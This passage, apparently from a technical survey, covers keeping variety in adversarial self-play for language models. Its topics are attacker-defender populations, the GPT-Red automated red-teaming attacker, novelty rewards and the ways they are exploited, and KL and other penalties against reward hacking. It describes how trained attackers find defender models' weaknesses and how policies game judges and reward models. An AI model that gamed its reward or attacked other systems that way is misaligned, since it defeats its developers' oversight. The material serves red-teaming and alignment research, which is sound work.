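2. Play every attacker against every defender and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a game in its own right, called the *meta-game*, where a player's move is to choose a member of the population. Solving it gives each member a probability.
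4. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn with those probabilities, and a new defender against attackers drawn in the same way. Each is an approximate best response to the other side's population.
5. Add the new members and return to step 2. Stop when they do hardly better than the existing mix.

For example, suppose two attackers have these success rates against two defenders:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
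|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Attacker 2 | 20% | 60% |

At equilibrium, the attacking side uses attacker 1 with probability 0.4 and attacker 2 with probability 0.6. Its success rate is then 44% against either defender (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20, or 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60). The defending side uses the same probabilities for defenders 1 and 2.

Now a third attacker trains against this mix of defenders and succeeds 90% of the time against defender 1 and 30% against defender 2. Its average success rate is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54%, ten points above the equilibrium. This gap measures how *exploitable* the defenders remain. Once attacker 3 joins, the new equilibrium drops attacker 1, which does worse than attacker 3 against both defenders, and uses attacker 3 40% of the time and attacker 2 60%. The attackers' success rate rises to 48%, and the defenders reduce their use of defender 1 from 40%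 to 30%.

Ma and colleagues solve the meta-game with Nash solvers and *fictitious play*, in which each side repeatedly responds to the average of the other's past choices.

The example also shows why adding a best response may not make a population more varied. Attacker 3 may be a better version of attacker 1, which would give the population three members of only two kinds. Ma and colleagues therefore include a measure of attack diversity when they analyse the meta-game.

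One simple version would add a bonus to a new attacker's score for results unlike those of existing members. Attacker 3's results (90, 30) are about 14 away from attacker 1's. A rival that succeeds 50% of the time against each defender is about 32 away from its nearest neighbour, attacker 2. If each unit of distance adds half a point, attacker 3 scores 54 + 7 = 61 and the rival 50 + 16 = 66, so the solver adds the rival. This version ignores the text of the attacks, so it would count two attackers with different methods but equal success rates as duplicates.

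Ma and colleagues also report that their game has the shape of a *spinning top*, a hypothesis from game theory that strategies of middling strength often beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, while there are fewer different strategies at very low and very high strength. A learner that trains against only one middling opponent can therefore cycle between strategies without getting stronger overall. This is a good reason to keep several opponents, but it doesn't show how many are enough or how different they have to be.

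### Many defenders in GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the largest test of the idea so far. In preliminary experiments with a single learning defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues report that training against many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's weakness. They trained the final attacker, which started from GPT-5.5, against a set of earlier OpenAI models.

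Adding defenders doesn't automatically produce more varied attacks. Suppose there are three defenders. One universal attack succeeds 60% of the time against each of them, and three specialised attacks each succeed 90% of the time against a different defender and 10% against the other two. An attacker that doesn't know which defender it faces averages about 37% with any specialised attack, so it should always use the universal one. If it can identify the defender, it needs all three specialised attacks, because the matching one succeeds 90% of the time.

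GPT-Red can do this because it sends trial attacks to the defender and reads the results before submitting its final attack. A population may therefore help less in games where the attacker sends a single prompt to an unknown defender. GPT-Red can still collapse if it finds a universal attack that beats all the specialised ones.

To test for specialisation, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of their attacker against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight. The successful attacks did not always transfer, so Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned different strategies for different opponents. Because the defenders were frozen, the result also suggests that having several targets can produce variety even if none of them learns.

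The evidence is more limited than the project's scale might suggest. Wallace and colleagues give no diversity figure for training with one defender or with many. They base their claim of strong diversity in the finished model on "qualitative inspection" and selected examples. The transfer test measures variety across defenders, so an attacker that repeats one specialised attack for each defender would also pass it.

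### Reading a transfer table

A table that sets attackers against defenders can also show whether learning opponents are making progress or going round in circles. Developers save both players at several points in training and play every saved attacker against every saved defender. Here are two invented examples, with attack success in per cent:

| | Progress: defender 1 | Progress: defender 2 | Progress: defender 3 | Cycle: defender 1 | Cycle: defender 2 | Cycle: defender 3 |
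|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Attacker 2 | 75 | 60 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| Attacker 3 | 85 | 75 | 60 | 10 | 80 | 60 |

The training log records only games between players from the same checkpoint, so it shows a steady 60% in both cases. In the first case, later attackers and defenders do better than earlier ones against every opponent. In the second, defender 2 has learned to stop attacker 1, but defender 3 has forgotten how. Keeping attacker 1 in the population would let defender 3 train against it.

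Wallace and colleagues made such a table for a self-play run and found that later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against all saved defenders. This is a sign of progress rather than cycling, though it doesn't show how many strategies the later attackers used.

Tables like the one for the nine frozen defenders need more careful reading, because attacks can fail to transfer for reasons other than variety. If defender B is stronger than defender A, attacks found against A may fail against B even though they are of the same kind as those that beat B, but attacks found against B should still work against A. Two defenders have different weaknesses when attacks fail to transfer in both directions. Testing each attack several times also helps, since an attack that works only half the time will often fail on a second attempt against the same defender.

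### Is a population of similar models diverse?

A large population of opponents can be no harder to beat than a single one if its members share the same weaknesses. Suppose there are 100 kinds of attack, each with a 50% chance of working against any given defender. If nine defenders have independent weaknesses, the expected number of attacks that work against all nine is 100 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.2. If the nine are near-copies with the same weaknesses, about 50 attacks work against all of them, and the attacker can collapse onto any one of those attacks.

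Real populations probably lie between these extremes. GPT-Red's defenders were largely models from one company, and later models often inherit data and training methods from earlier ones. The failed transfers show that the defenders' weaknesses were not identical. But Wallace and colleagues describe a style of attack that reliably works against a wide range of models, so some weaknesses are widely shared.

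Different base models may add more variety than further checkpoints of the same one. In *Reflections and Fragments*, the attackers built on Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models changed in different ways during training. Separate runs from the same starting point can also diverge, as Tava's did in their mix of attack families, so repeated runs could supply population members, but only if someone checks that they differ. Near-identical columns in a transfer table suggest that two defenders have much the same weaknesses and that one of them adds little.

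### Opponents that have to stay realistic

An opponent meant to represent something in the real world may stop resembling it as it learns. *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair* describes a model that alternates between planting bugs in programs and fixing them, with unit tests as the only check. As the fixer improved, the generator made harder bugs, but these could become less like the bugs programmers encounter. The model then got better at repairing its own bugs but worse at repairing real ones. The paper proposes anchoring the self-play to keep it closer to real bugs.

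A diversity measure might not have caught this, because bugs can be varied and unrealistic at the same time. Testing on real bugs did.

A simulated user that developers prompt but do not train is also a static opponent, and an assistant can learn habits that suit only that user. Raising the simulated user's sampling temperature varies its replies but may not add new kinds of user. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments on puzzles, a higher temperature did not bring back solutions that a trained model had stopped producing.

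Training the simulated user to make the assistant fail would put more pressure on the assistant, but it could also produce requests that no real person would make. It may be safer to use several simulators built on different models, give them explicitly different goals, and reserve one simulator and a set of real conversations for testing. If the assistant does well with the training simulators but poorly on the reserved tests, it has adapted to those simulators rather than to users.

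### What each choice costs

Memory often limits which arrangements are practical. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's records. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB to train, before counting the memory for processing text, but only about 14 GB to run. Two adapters with 80 million parameters each together add less than 3 GB to a frozen model. The memory figures below use these numbers for players with 7 billion parameters and exclude the reward model and the reference model.

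| Opponent | Evidence on diversity | Compute cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | Attackers often collapse onto a few modes | One model trains and one runs: about 126 GB | To probe one fixed system, or to give a weak player a head start |
| Separate learning model | Tava's attackers still lost 37% to 39% of their embedding distance | Two models train: about 224 GB | When the roles need different models, and the defender can keep pace |
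| Same weights in both roles | Liu and colleagues found 21.8% more diversity than with a static defender | One model trains on both roles: about 112 GB | When all the weights must train but there is room for only one model |
| Separate adapters on one frozen model | La Malfa and colleagues found less word overlap, but no consistent gain in variety of meaning | About 17 GB; 100 steps with a 14-billion-parameter model took roughly four to five hours on three H200 processors | When memory is short, with checks for unstable output |
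| Population | Wallace and colleagues report less collapse, without a diversity figure | With nine frozen defenders, about 238 GB if all stay loaded, or 126 GB if they load in turn; each member that learns needs its own training | When the defender must withstand many kinds of attack, and the members have different weaknesses |

The compute a population needs also grows with the number of games. Ten attackers and ten defenders make 100 pairings, so filling the transfer table at 200 games per pairing takes 20,000 games. Each new attacker then adds only 2,000. GPT-Red used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production GPT-5 models. A smaller project can start with a few saved checkpoints and one or two models from other families, and add a new member only when the table shows that it has a weakness the existing members lack.

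## Rewarding novelty directly

New opponents affect variety only indirectly, by changing which outputs win. Developers can also pay a player for being different. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds such a payment to the training of an attacker, which then maximises the average of

*R* − *b* KL − λ ln π(*x*) + Σ λ_i *B_i*(*x*).

Here *R* is the reward for the reply to attack *x*, the next two terms are a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and each *B_i* rewards the novelty of the attack. The paper uses two novelty rewards, based on different measures of text similarity. The novelty reward for an attack shrinks each time the attacker repeats it, which encourages different attacks. The paper argues that a stronger KL penalty is a poor substitute because it holds the attacker close to a reference model that may be bad at attacking.

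Later methods differ mainly in what they compare an output with and in how they stop bad outputs from earning novelty.

### What to compare an output with

One option is a memory of the player's earlier outputs. If *M* is the memory and sim measures similarity from 0 to 1, the novelty of output *y* can be

1 − max sim(*y*, *m*), taken over all *m* in *M*,

so a near-copy of anything in the memory earns almost nothing.

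R-Zero, the task-setter and solver method from earlier sections, compares each question only with the current batch. It sorts the batch into groups of similarly worded questions and subtracts |*C*| / |*B*| from each question's reward, where |*C*| is the size of the question's group and |*B*| is the size of the batch. In a batch of 128 questions, each question in a group of 32 loses 0.25.

When several agents answer the same prompt, agent *i* can earn the distance to the closest answer from any other agent,

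min (1 − cos(*y_i*, *y_j*)) / 2, taken over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where cos is the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. Using the closest answer matters. If five of six answers are identical and the sixth is 0.5 away, an average distance would pay each of the five copies 0.1. The closest distance pays them nothing.

What outputs are compared against affects the kind of variety that results. A batch penalty can keep two modes in use at once. Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%, and each loses *w* times its share of the batch. If the stronger attack has share *p*, their rewards are equal when 0.9 − *wp* = 0.5 − *w*(1 − *p*), or *p* = 0.5 + 0.2/*w*. At *w* = 1 the split settles at 70% to 30%, but below *w* = 0.4 the attacker ends up using only the stronger attack.

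A memory would not maintain that split, because once it contains both attacks, neither earns a novelty reward and the stronger one is again the better choice. A memory therefore pushes a player towards modes it has never used. This suits a task-setter better than a policy that should keep several good answers available, because the solver has already practised the task-setter's old tasks.

Rewarding agents for differing from each other doesn't make any single agent's outputs varied. Six agents could each repeat one answer forever and still receive the full novelty reward, as long as the six answers differed.

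### How much to pay

Suppose the reward is success + *w* × novelty, and a policy can produce a familiar output with success 0.9 and novelty 0.1, a new one with 0.5 and 0.8, or nonsense with 0 and 1. The rewards at three weights are:

| *w* | Familiar | New | Nonsense | Nonsense, if only valid outputs earn novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
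| 3 | 1.20 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 0 |

The new output scores higher than the familiar one when 0.5 + 0.8*w* exceeds 0.9 + 0.1*w*, which happens when *w* is above 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Nonsense scores higher than the new output when *w* exceeds 0.5 + 0.8*w*, which happens when *w* is above 2.5. Any weight between 0.57 and 2.5 therefore seems safe.

The safe range may be narrower in practice, because nonsense already scores higher than the familiar output when *w* is above 1. Early in training, most GRPO groups may contain no new output. At *w* = 2, a group of familiar outputs (scoring 1.1 each) and one piece of nonsense (scoring 2.0) would train the policy towards nonsense.

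Rewarding novelty only when the output is valid removes this problem at any weight, so the threshold at 2.5 no longer applies. The bar for validity still has to be low enough to admit the new output, which a minimum success of 0.6 would exclude. If 0.5 means that an attack works half the time, and only successful attempts receive the novelty bonus, the new attack receives its bonus only half the time. Its average reward is then 0.5 + 0.4*w*, compared with 0.9 + 0.09*w* for the familiar attack, so the weight has to exceed about 1.29 for the new attack to score higher.

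DARLING, a 2025 method that *Forty Shades of Blue* uses as a baseline, multiplies quality by diversity instead of adding them, so there is no weight to choose. In the example, the familiar output scores 0.09, the new one 0.40 and nonsense 0. But a poor output with success 0.1 and novelty 1 would score 0.10, which also beats the familiar one.

### Six roles in one policy

*Forty Shades of Blue* combines a quality threshold with the closest-answer formula in a method called MoDA, which trains a single policy to play six roles:

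1. Give the policy the same request six times, with a different system instruction each time, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6".
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, add 100 times the distance to the closest of the other five answers.
4. Deduct penalties for excessive length, switching language and mentioning the role.
5. Update the policy with GRPO, treating the six answers as one group.

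The threshold depends on the prompt. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt five times, and the threshold is the lowest of the five scores plus a fraction α of the gap between the highest and the average. For scores of 2, 4, 5, 5 and 9 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 4, so an answer can earn the novelty reward while scoring below the starting model's average of 5.

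After training, developers can use the roles to get varied answers or leave them out to get a single ordinary one. With written reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B's mean embedding distance on held-out open-ended prompts rose from 0.132 to 0.482. The strongest baseline, DivPO, which trains on pairs in which a rare good answer is preferred to a common bad one, reached 0.274. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, measured without roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, although most of the gain came from two of them. With reasoning switched on, accuracy rose by only one point.

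A set of shorter runs shows how much the weight and the threshold matter. Accuracy here is the average on the same seven benchmarks when the policy answers in its roles:

| Training | Accuracy | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| None, role instructions only | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality reward only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Quality + 1 × novelty | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × novelty | 5.7% | 0.976 |
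| Quality + 100 × novelty | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA, with the threshold | 71.6% | 0.257 |
| MoDA, with "You are Role 1" every time | 69.9% | 0.239 |

Without a threshold, raising the weight from 1 to 10 destroyed the policy's accuracy, much as nonsense takes over in the worked example. With the threshold, a weight of 100 did not. These weights are not comparable with those in the example, because the scores have different scales.

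In the last row, giving all six answers the same role produced nearly as much variety as giving them different ones, so most of the variety probably came from the reward rather than the roles. The roles still provide a way to switch between varied and ordinary answers.

Quality still fell on some tasks despite the threshold. On NoveltyBench, a set of creative prompts, the version with reasoning raised embedding distance from 0.258 to 0.800, but its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On a task asking for follow-up research ideas, the version without reasoning became only slightly more varied, and its quality fell a little.

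### Tasks that only look different

A novelty reward can work as designed and still fail to produce useful variety. Li and colleagues found this in R-Zero, where the setter's repetition penalty kept falling while its questions became more repetitive. The penalty covered only the current batch, so the setter could reuse questions from earlier rounds. It also compared wording, so the setter could reuse the same procedure in a new story. Li and colleagues call this the *diversity illusion*, and their method, R-Diverse, addresses both causes.

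R-Diverse turns each question into code so that it can compare procedures instead of wording. A coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, writes a Python function that would solve the question, without comments and with generic names such as x and y in place of chickens or apples. The numbers in the question become default inputs, which separates them from the procedure. A second model embeds the code, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings measures how alike the questions are. The code needs to have roughly the right structure, but it doesn't have to be correct.

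The memory stores embeddings of questions from earlier rounds, keeping only those of suitable difficulty (where, for example, the largest group of matching answers makes up 30% to 80% of the solver's attempts). A new question then loses

0.5 × max(0, *S*_max − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, *S*_mean − 0.25),

where *S*_max is its similarity to the closest stored question and *S*_mean its average similarity to all of them. The first term catches near-copies. The second catches a question that copies nothing in particular but belongs to a type the setter has already used heavily. If *S*_max is 0.9 and *S*_mean is 0.35, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

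The setter's full reward is min(*s*, 1 − *s*) minus this penalty and the batch penalty, which now groups questions by code. Since the difficulty part is at most 0.5, a penalty of 0.25 halves the best possible reward. The memory therefore discourages repetition without ruling it out. Before the batch penalty, the setter can still earn 0.25 for an exact copy of a question of ideal difficulty, which is more than it earns for a new question on which nine of ten answers agree.

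R-Diverse also draws 30% of the solver's training questions from the memory, so that the solver does not forget old skills as the questions change. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* uses its store of past failures only for replay. Each stored item has replay priority (1 − *r*) + *c* √(ln *N* / (*n* + 1)), where *r* is the item's latest reward, *n* the number of times training has replayed it and *N* the number of stored items. Hard and rarely replayed cases therefore come up more often, but the attacker gets no extra reward for producing a new kind of attack.

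### Results of R-Diverse

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models and averaged their accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | R-Zero, 3 rounds | R-Zero, 5 rounds | R-Diverse, 3 rounds | R-Diverse, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

After three rounds, R-Diverse leads R-Zero by only 1.6 and 0.7 points. The gap widens in later rounds, as R-Zero declines and R-Diverse keeps improving. Another method, Socratic-Zero, scored 56.1 with the larger model, above R-Diverse's score after three rounds but slightly below its score after five. Unlike R-Diverse, Socratic-Zero has the help of an external model, which supplies its questions.

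The smaller model's steady improvement is partly due to one volatile benchmark, AIME25, on which its score ranged from 2.2 to 16.0 across rounds. Without AIME25, the average dips slightly in the fourth round but is still highest after the fifth.

Removing either idea lowered the smaller model's average, from 52.6 to 49.6 without the memory and to 50.5 without the comparison through code. If these runs also lasted five rounds, as the full method's score suggests, either idea alone prevented most of R-Zero's fall to 42.9. Embedding the questions directly, without first turning them into code, gave an average of 50.8.

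The setter still produced questions of the right difficulty despite the novelty penalties. When marked against GPT-4o's answers, the solver that the setter had trained against got between 47% and 51% of each round's questions right. Later questions were also harder. The solver from the first round got 55% of the first round's questions right and 41% of the fifth's.

R-Diverse requires tasks that can be written as programs, and Li and colleagues concede that it may not work in domains that are hard to formalise. Persuasive attack prompts are one such domain, because no Python function captures what two of them have in common. A developer could instead ask a model to describe the trick in each attack, leaving out the topic, and compare the descriptions. Those descriptions would be harder to check than code, and R-Diverse provides no evidence that this approach would work.

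### How a novelty measure gets exploited

R-Zero's problem-setting model exploited its novelty measure by changing a problem's story while keeping the solution procedure the same. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, one base model, GLM-4-9B, mixed languages so often that it needed a much larger penalty than the others. It also learned to add needless preambles because the reward model gave higher scores to long answers. Removing the preambles raised its NoveltyBench score from 2.7 to 3.3.

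The clearest sign of exploitation is a gap between the measure in the reward and a measure that training never uses. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question duplicated any of its three closest predecessors. For R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, even as the repetition penalty fell. For R-Diverse, it fell from 59% to 53%. These percentages are probably too high, because Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer "duplicate" when in doubt, but they used the same instructions for both methods. They also report that R-Diverse lowers repetition as measured by their own code embeddings, but this is weaker evidence because R-Diverse trains the setter to lower that figure.

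Another sign is that novelty rises while a measure the developers care about, such as the solver's accuracy or the attack success rate, stalls. When a policy trained only for novelty answered in its roles, its embedding distance reached 0.993, close to that of unrelated texts, and its accuracy was 10.7%.

Reading the most novel outputs can reveal faults that neither number shows. Li and colleagues print several questions as examples of growing difficulty, and at least two are flawed. A fifth-round question asks for a number *n* such that dividing a certain quantity by any divisor of *n* leaves a prime remainder. No such *n* exists, because 1 is a divisor of every number and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0. A third-round question asks when a count of sequences is a multiple of 100, but the count is infinite.

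R-Diverse does little to exclude such questions. It instructs its coding model to guess the intended meaning of a flawed question and write code anyway, so the question can still count as new. The difficulty reward doesn't test validity either, because a solver may well give conflicting answers to an unanswerable question. Checking that each question has an answer before rewarding its novelty would serve the same purpose as the threshold in MoDA.

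### Separate training data

Developers can also make agents specialise without rewarding novelty, which leaves no novelty measure to exploit. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, start with three generators and three critics, all copies of one model, and train each on its own outputs:

1. Each generator answers a question.
2. Each critic reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a revised answer.
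3. The majority of the final answers becomes the label *ŷ*.
4. Generator *n* trains on {(*x*, *y_n*) : *y_n* = *ŷ*}, which are its own first answers that match the label.
5. Critic *n* trains on its own exchanges that ended at the label, in a chosen mix of cases where the first answer was wrong and cases where it was already right.

The trained agents then repeat the process. This is supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning and no answer key.

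Over five rounds on competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% with Phi-3 (4 billion parameters) and from 22.5% to 28.2% with Mistral 7B. A single model trained on the pooled answers stopped improving after one round and then got worse. Its answers also became much more alike, while the separately trained agents' answers stayed about as different by one measure and became more different by another. Raising the single model's temperature to 2 still left it less accurate than the separately trained agents.

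The likely mechanism is the chance drift that narrows a single policy. Each copy may become narrower, but different copies can settle on different methods, though they won't always. If three copies start out using two methods equally often and each drifts at random to one of them, all three end on the same method 25% of the time. If they start with a 90–10 split, this happens 73% of the time. Separate data should therefore preserve variety better when the starting model is still varied.

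As in R-Zero, wrong majority answers can become training labels. The method also takes a lot of compute. The open models needed 120 to 240 GB of graphics memory, and running the trained agents took 12 to 24 hours. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest sharing weights between agents to reduce the training needed, but a simple version of that idea did poorly. With Llama 3, giving each agent only an ID and a task description in the prompt produced 50.8% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for separately trained agents and 51.6% for ordinary debate between untrained copies.

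## Regularising the players

A novelty reward encourages a player to change its behaviour, while regularisation limits that change by adding a term to the player's objective or restricting its updates. In a game, this limits how far a player can exploit errors in the reward, and it can reduce cycling, in which two players keep adapting to each other.

### How a penalty damps a chase

Suppose an attacker has two tricks, A and B, and a defender can prepare for only one at a time. An attack succeeds when the defender has prepared for the other trick, so at equilibrium each player chooses A and B equally often. After each round, the attacker reduces its use of A by half the amount by which the defender's preparation for A exceeds 50%, and the defender increases its preparation for A by half the amount by which the attacker's use of A exceeds 50%.

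If the attacker starts at 60% and the defender at 50%, the defender moves towards A, the attacker moves towards B, the defender follows, and they circle the equilibrium. Their distance from the equilibrium is √(*x*² + *y*²), where *x* and *y* are the players' distances from 50%. It starts at 10 points and grows by 12% a round, reaching about 31 points after ten rounds.

If a penalty also moves each player a quarter of the way back to 50:50 in every round, the gap shrinks by 10% a round and is 3.5 points after ten rounds.

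That penalty pulled both players towards the true equilibrium, but a real reference model seldom matches that equilibrium. If the attacker's reference uses A 80% of the time, the players settle with the attacker at 56% and the defender at 62%. An attacker free of the penalty could then switch to B and succeed 62% of the time instead of 50%. A penalty a fifth as strong would move the settling point much closer to the equilibrium (50.3% and 53%), but the players would spiral away from that point unless they took smaller steps.

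### What KL penalties have done about reward hacking

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported the first careful test of the KL penalty, and the results were discouraging. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies under penalties of several strengths and plotted the gold score against the divergence from the starting policy. The strength of the penalty made no measurable difference to the curve. A penalised policy stopped drifting sooner, so they compared the penalty to early stopping. At a given divergence, a penalised policy also had a higher proxy score than an unpenalised one but no higher gold score, so the gap between the reward it received and the quality of its outputs was wider. They warn that the result could be sensitive to their training settings.

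*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the converse point that stopping training at a chosen divergence is an implicit KL penalty. It also points out that penalised policies must differ from unpenalised ones at the same divergence, since they earn more proxy reward. So two policies with equal gold scores could have different modes, and a plot of those scores would not show the difference.

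*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferences. In its experiments, a length penalty changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not fix overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

More recent results are kinder to the penalty. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared several restraints on policies trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The first two columns of results below come from a test with a known gold reward, and the last two from a test of over-cautious refusals:

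| Restraint | Gold score | Proxy minus gold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty, strength 0.02 | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Limit on change per update | 3.68 | 1.55 | 20.1% | 89.5% |
| Cap on the reward | 3.72 | 1.48 | 19.5% | 89.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Penalty on known exploits | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

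The KL penalty closed about a quarter of the gap and raised true quality. This need not contradict the older finding, because Beigi and colleagues compare finished runs, not policies at equal divergence. The run without the penalty might have achieved the same result if stopped earlier.

The paper's own method, in the last row, reconstructs a reward function from the policy's behaviour, finds the features that are unusually active in known exploits, and penalises them. It therefore needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hacking and can't target an exploit nobody has noticed.

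### Other penalties

A *chi-squared* penalty, (*b*/2)(Σ *p*²/*p*_ref − 1), behaves like a KL penalty of strength *b* for small changes but grows much faster for large ones. Its optimum is

*p*(*y*) = *p*_ref(*y*) × max(0, *R*(*y*) − Λ) / *b*,

where Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Probability now grows in proportion to reward, where the KL optimum grows exponentially. Take the earlier example of an output that occurs once in 10,000 responses and scores 1.0 too high. At *b* = 0.1, the KL optimum gives it 69% of the probability and the chi-squared optimum gives it 0.11%.

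There are two costs. A rare output that really is better by 1.0 also gets only 0.11%. And the chi-squared optimum can remove a mode altogether. If two equally common modes differ in reward by 0.2, the worse one keeps 12% under the KL penalty and nothing under the chi-squared penalty. So it protects against rare overscored outputs, but it is a poor choice for someone whose main worry is losing modes that score slightly lower. (These figures describe the optimum, which a short run may not reach.)

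In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) let the policy move far from its starting point but steer it away from sharp peaks in the reward. They reason that if a small change to an output changes its score a lot, the score is probably wrong, because true quality seldom changes so abruptly. Their objective is the average reward minus γ times the squared length of the policy's gradient. Estimating the extra term takes a second gradient computation at slightly shifted weights.

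They report that this worked better than a KL penalty, whether the reward came from a reward model, a rule or a judge. In one run with a judge, a small Qwen model's gradient norm grew just as the model began to exploit the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm is easy to log, so it is a useful early warning even for people who don't use the method.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and that it does not cover regions where the reward is flat but wrong. A judge that accepts every confident assertion creates a large region of this kind, because it gives many wrong answers the same high reward. The method may also do little about cycling. In the game with two tricks, the attacker's gradient depends only on what the defender does, so the attacker can't make it smaller by changing its own mix of tricks.

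### Capable and weak starting models

A KL penalty can help or hinder, depending on what it holds the policy close to. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a setting simple enough for proofs. A one-layer language model learns to write a path between two points of a network, and any valid path earns a reward of 1. They measured diversity as the number of different correct paths in 100 attempts.

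Without a penalty, the policy reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs and kept narrowing until it had only one path for each. As its variety shrank, further training also lowered its accuracy on new pairs. With a penalty, the policy kept many paths, but its training accuracy levelled off below 100%. Stronger penalties preserved more paths but reduced accuracy further.

Their theorem explains the trade. When training settles, each possible next step *k* either has probability zero or has a probability proportional to

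*q*_base(*k*) exp(*v*(*k*)/λ),

where *q*_base(*k*) is its probability in the starting model, *v*(*k*) is the probability that the step belongs to a valid path, and λ is the penalty strength.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and there are two good next steps, which always lead to valid paths, while the bad steps never do. Training multiplies the odds of choosing a good step over a bad one by exp(2), or 7.4. If the starting model gives each good step 40%, their combined share rises from 80% to 97% and stays evenly split. If it gives each only 1%, their combined share rises from 2% to 13%, and the policy still fails most of the time. A weak model gains even less than this, because it often goes wrong later on the path, which lowers *v* even for a good step.

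Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains conflicting reports about KL penalties. The experiments used a tiny model and artificial planning tasks, so the numbers won't carry over. But there is little reason to doubt the direction of the effect, because the formula is the familiar KL optimum applied one step at a time.

The two players in a game may therefore need different penalties. A safety-trained model is a capable defender, but it may refuse to write attacks when told to play the attacker. A strong penalty would then preserve those refusals. Fine-tuning the attacker on varied examples first, and using the result as its reference model, should work better than removing its penalty.

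### Setting the KL penalty

Published experiments use penalty strengths from 0.005 to 1, but these are hard to compare. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the strength by ten. Averaging the penalty over the tokens of a 200-token response, rather than summing it, makes it 200 times weaker.

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the sampled tokens. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common estimators, K1 and K3. If *r* is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, K1 is −ln *r* and K3 is *r* − 1 − ln *r*. Suppose the policy gives the only two possible tokens probabilities of 50% each, and the reference model gives them 25% and 75%. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average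 0.14, the true divergence, but K3 varies less and is never negative.

An estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient, depending on where the code puts it:

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | No effect on average, sometimes unstable |
| K3 | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse of accuracy | Wrong gradient, but stable training |

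Putting the K1 estimator in the loss adds noise but no KL penalty, because its gradient averages zero. The mistake is easy to miss because the log still shows a KL term. GRPO commonly uses the K3 estimator in the loss. Its gradient resembles that of a forward KL penalty on each token, which may be why it trains stably.

Shah and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and got the best results with K1 in the reward. Compared with K3 in the loss, at a penalty strength of 0.05, it gave the Qwen model relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside its training. The Llama model gained 16% and 4%. Weaker penalties gave higher accuracy throughout, but the reward came from a verifier, so a penalty had little to protect against.

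A penalty helped more when training was *asynchronous*, meaning that the policy learns from outputs of an older version of itself. Asynchronous runs without a penalty became unstable, and a penalty strength of 0.005 was enough to stabilise them. Adversarial training is often asynchronous because generating long exchanges between two models is slow.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus acts like a KL penalty whose reference model gives every token the same probability. Such a model writes gibberish, so the bonus has to stay small. Suppose one token out of 100,000 is right and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. With a bonus strength of 0.05, the optimal policy gives the right token 99.98% of the probability. At 0.1, it gives that token only 18%. A real sentence usually allows several good tokens, but raising the bonus can make the text incoherent just as suddenly.

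A policy has too little entropy when it is certain of nearly every token but its attempts still earn different rewards. Mixed languages, odd words and growing length are signs of too much. Between these extremes, token entropy is a poor measure of mode coverage, as the section on measurement explained, so a developer who raises the entropy bonus until entropy looks healthy should not assume that variety has returned.

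### Renewing the reference model

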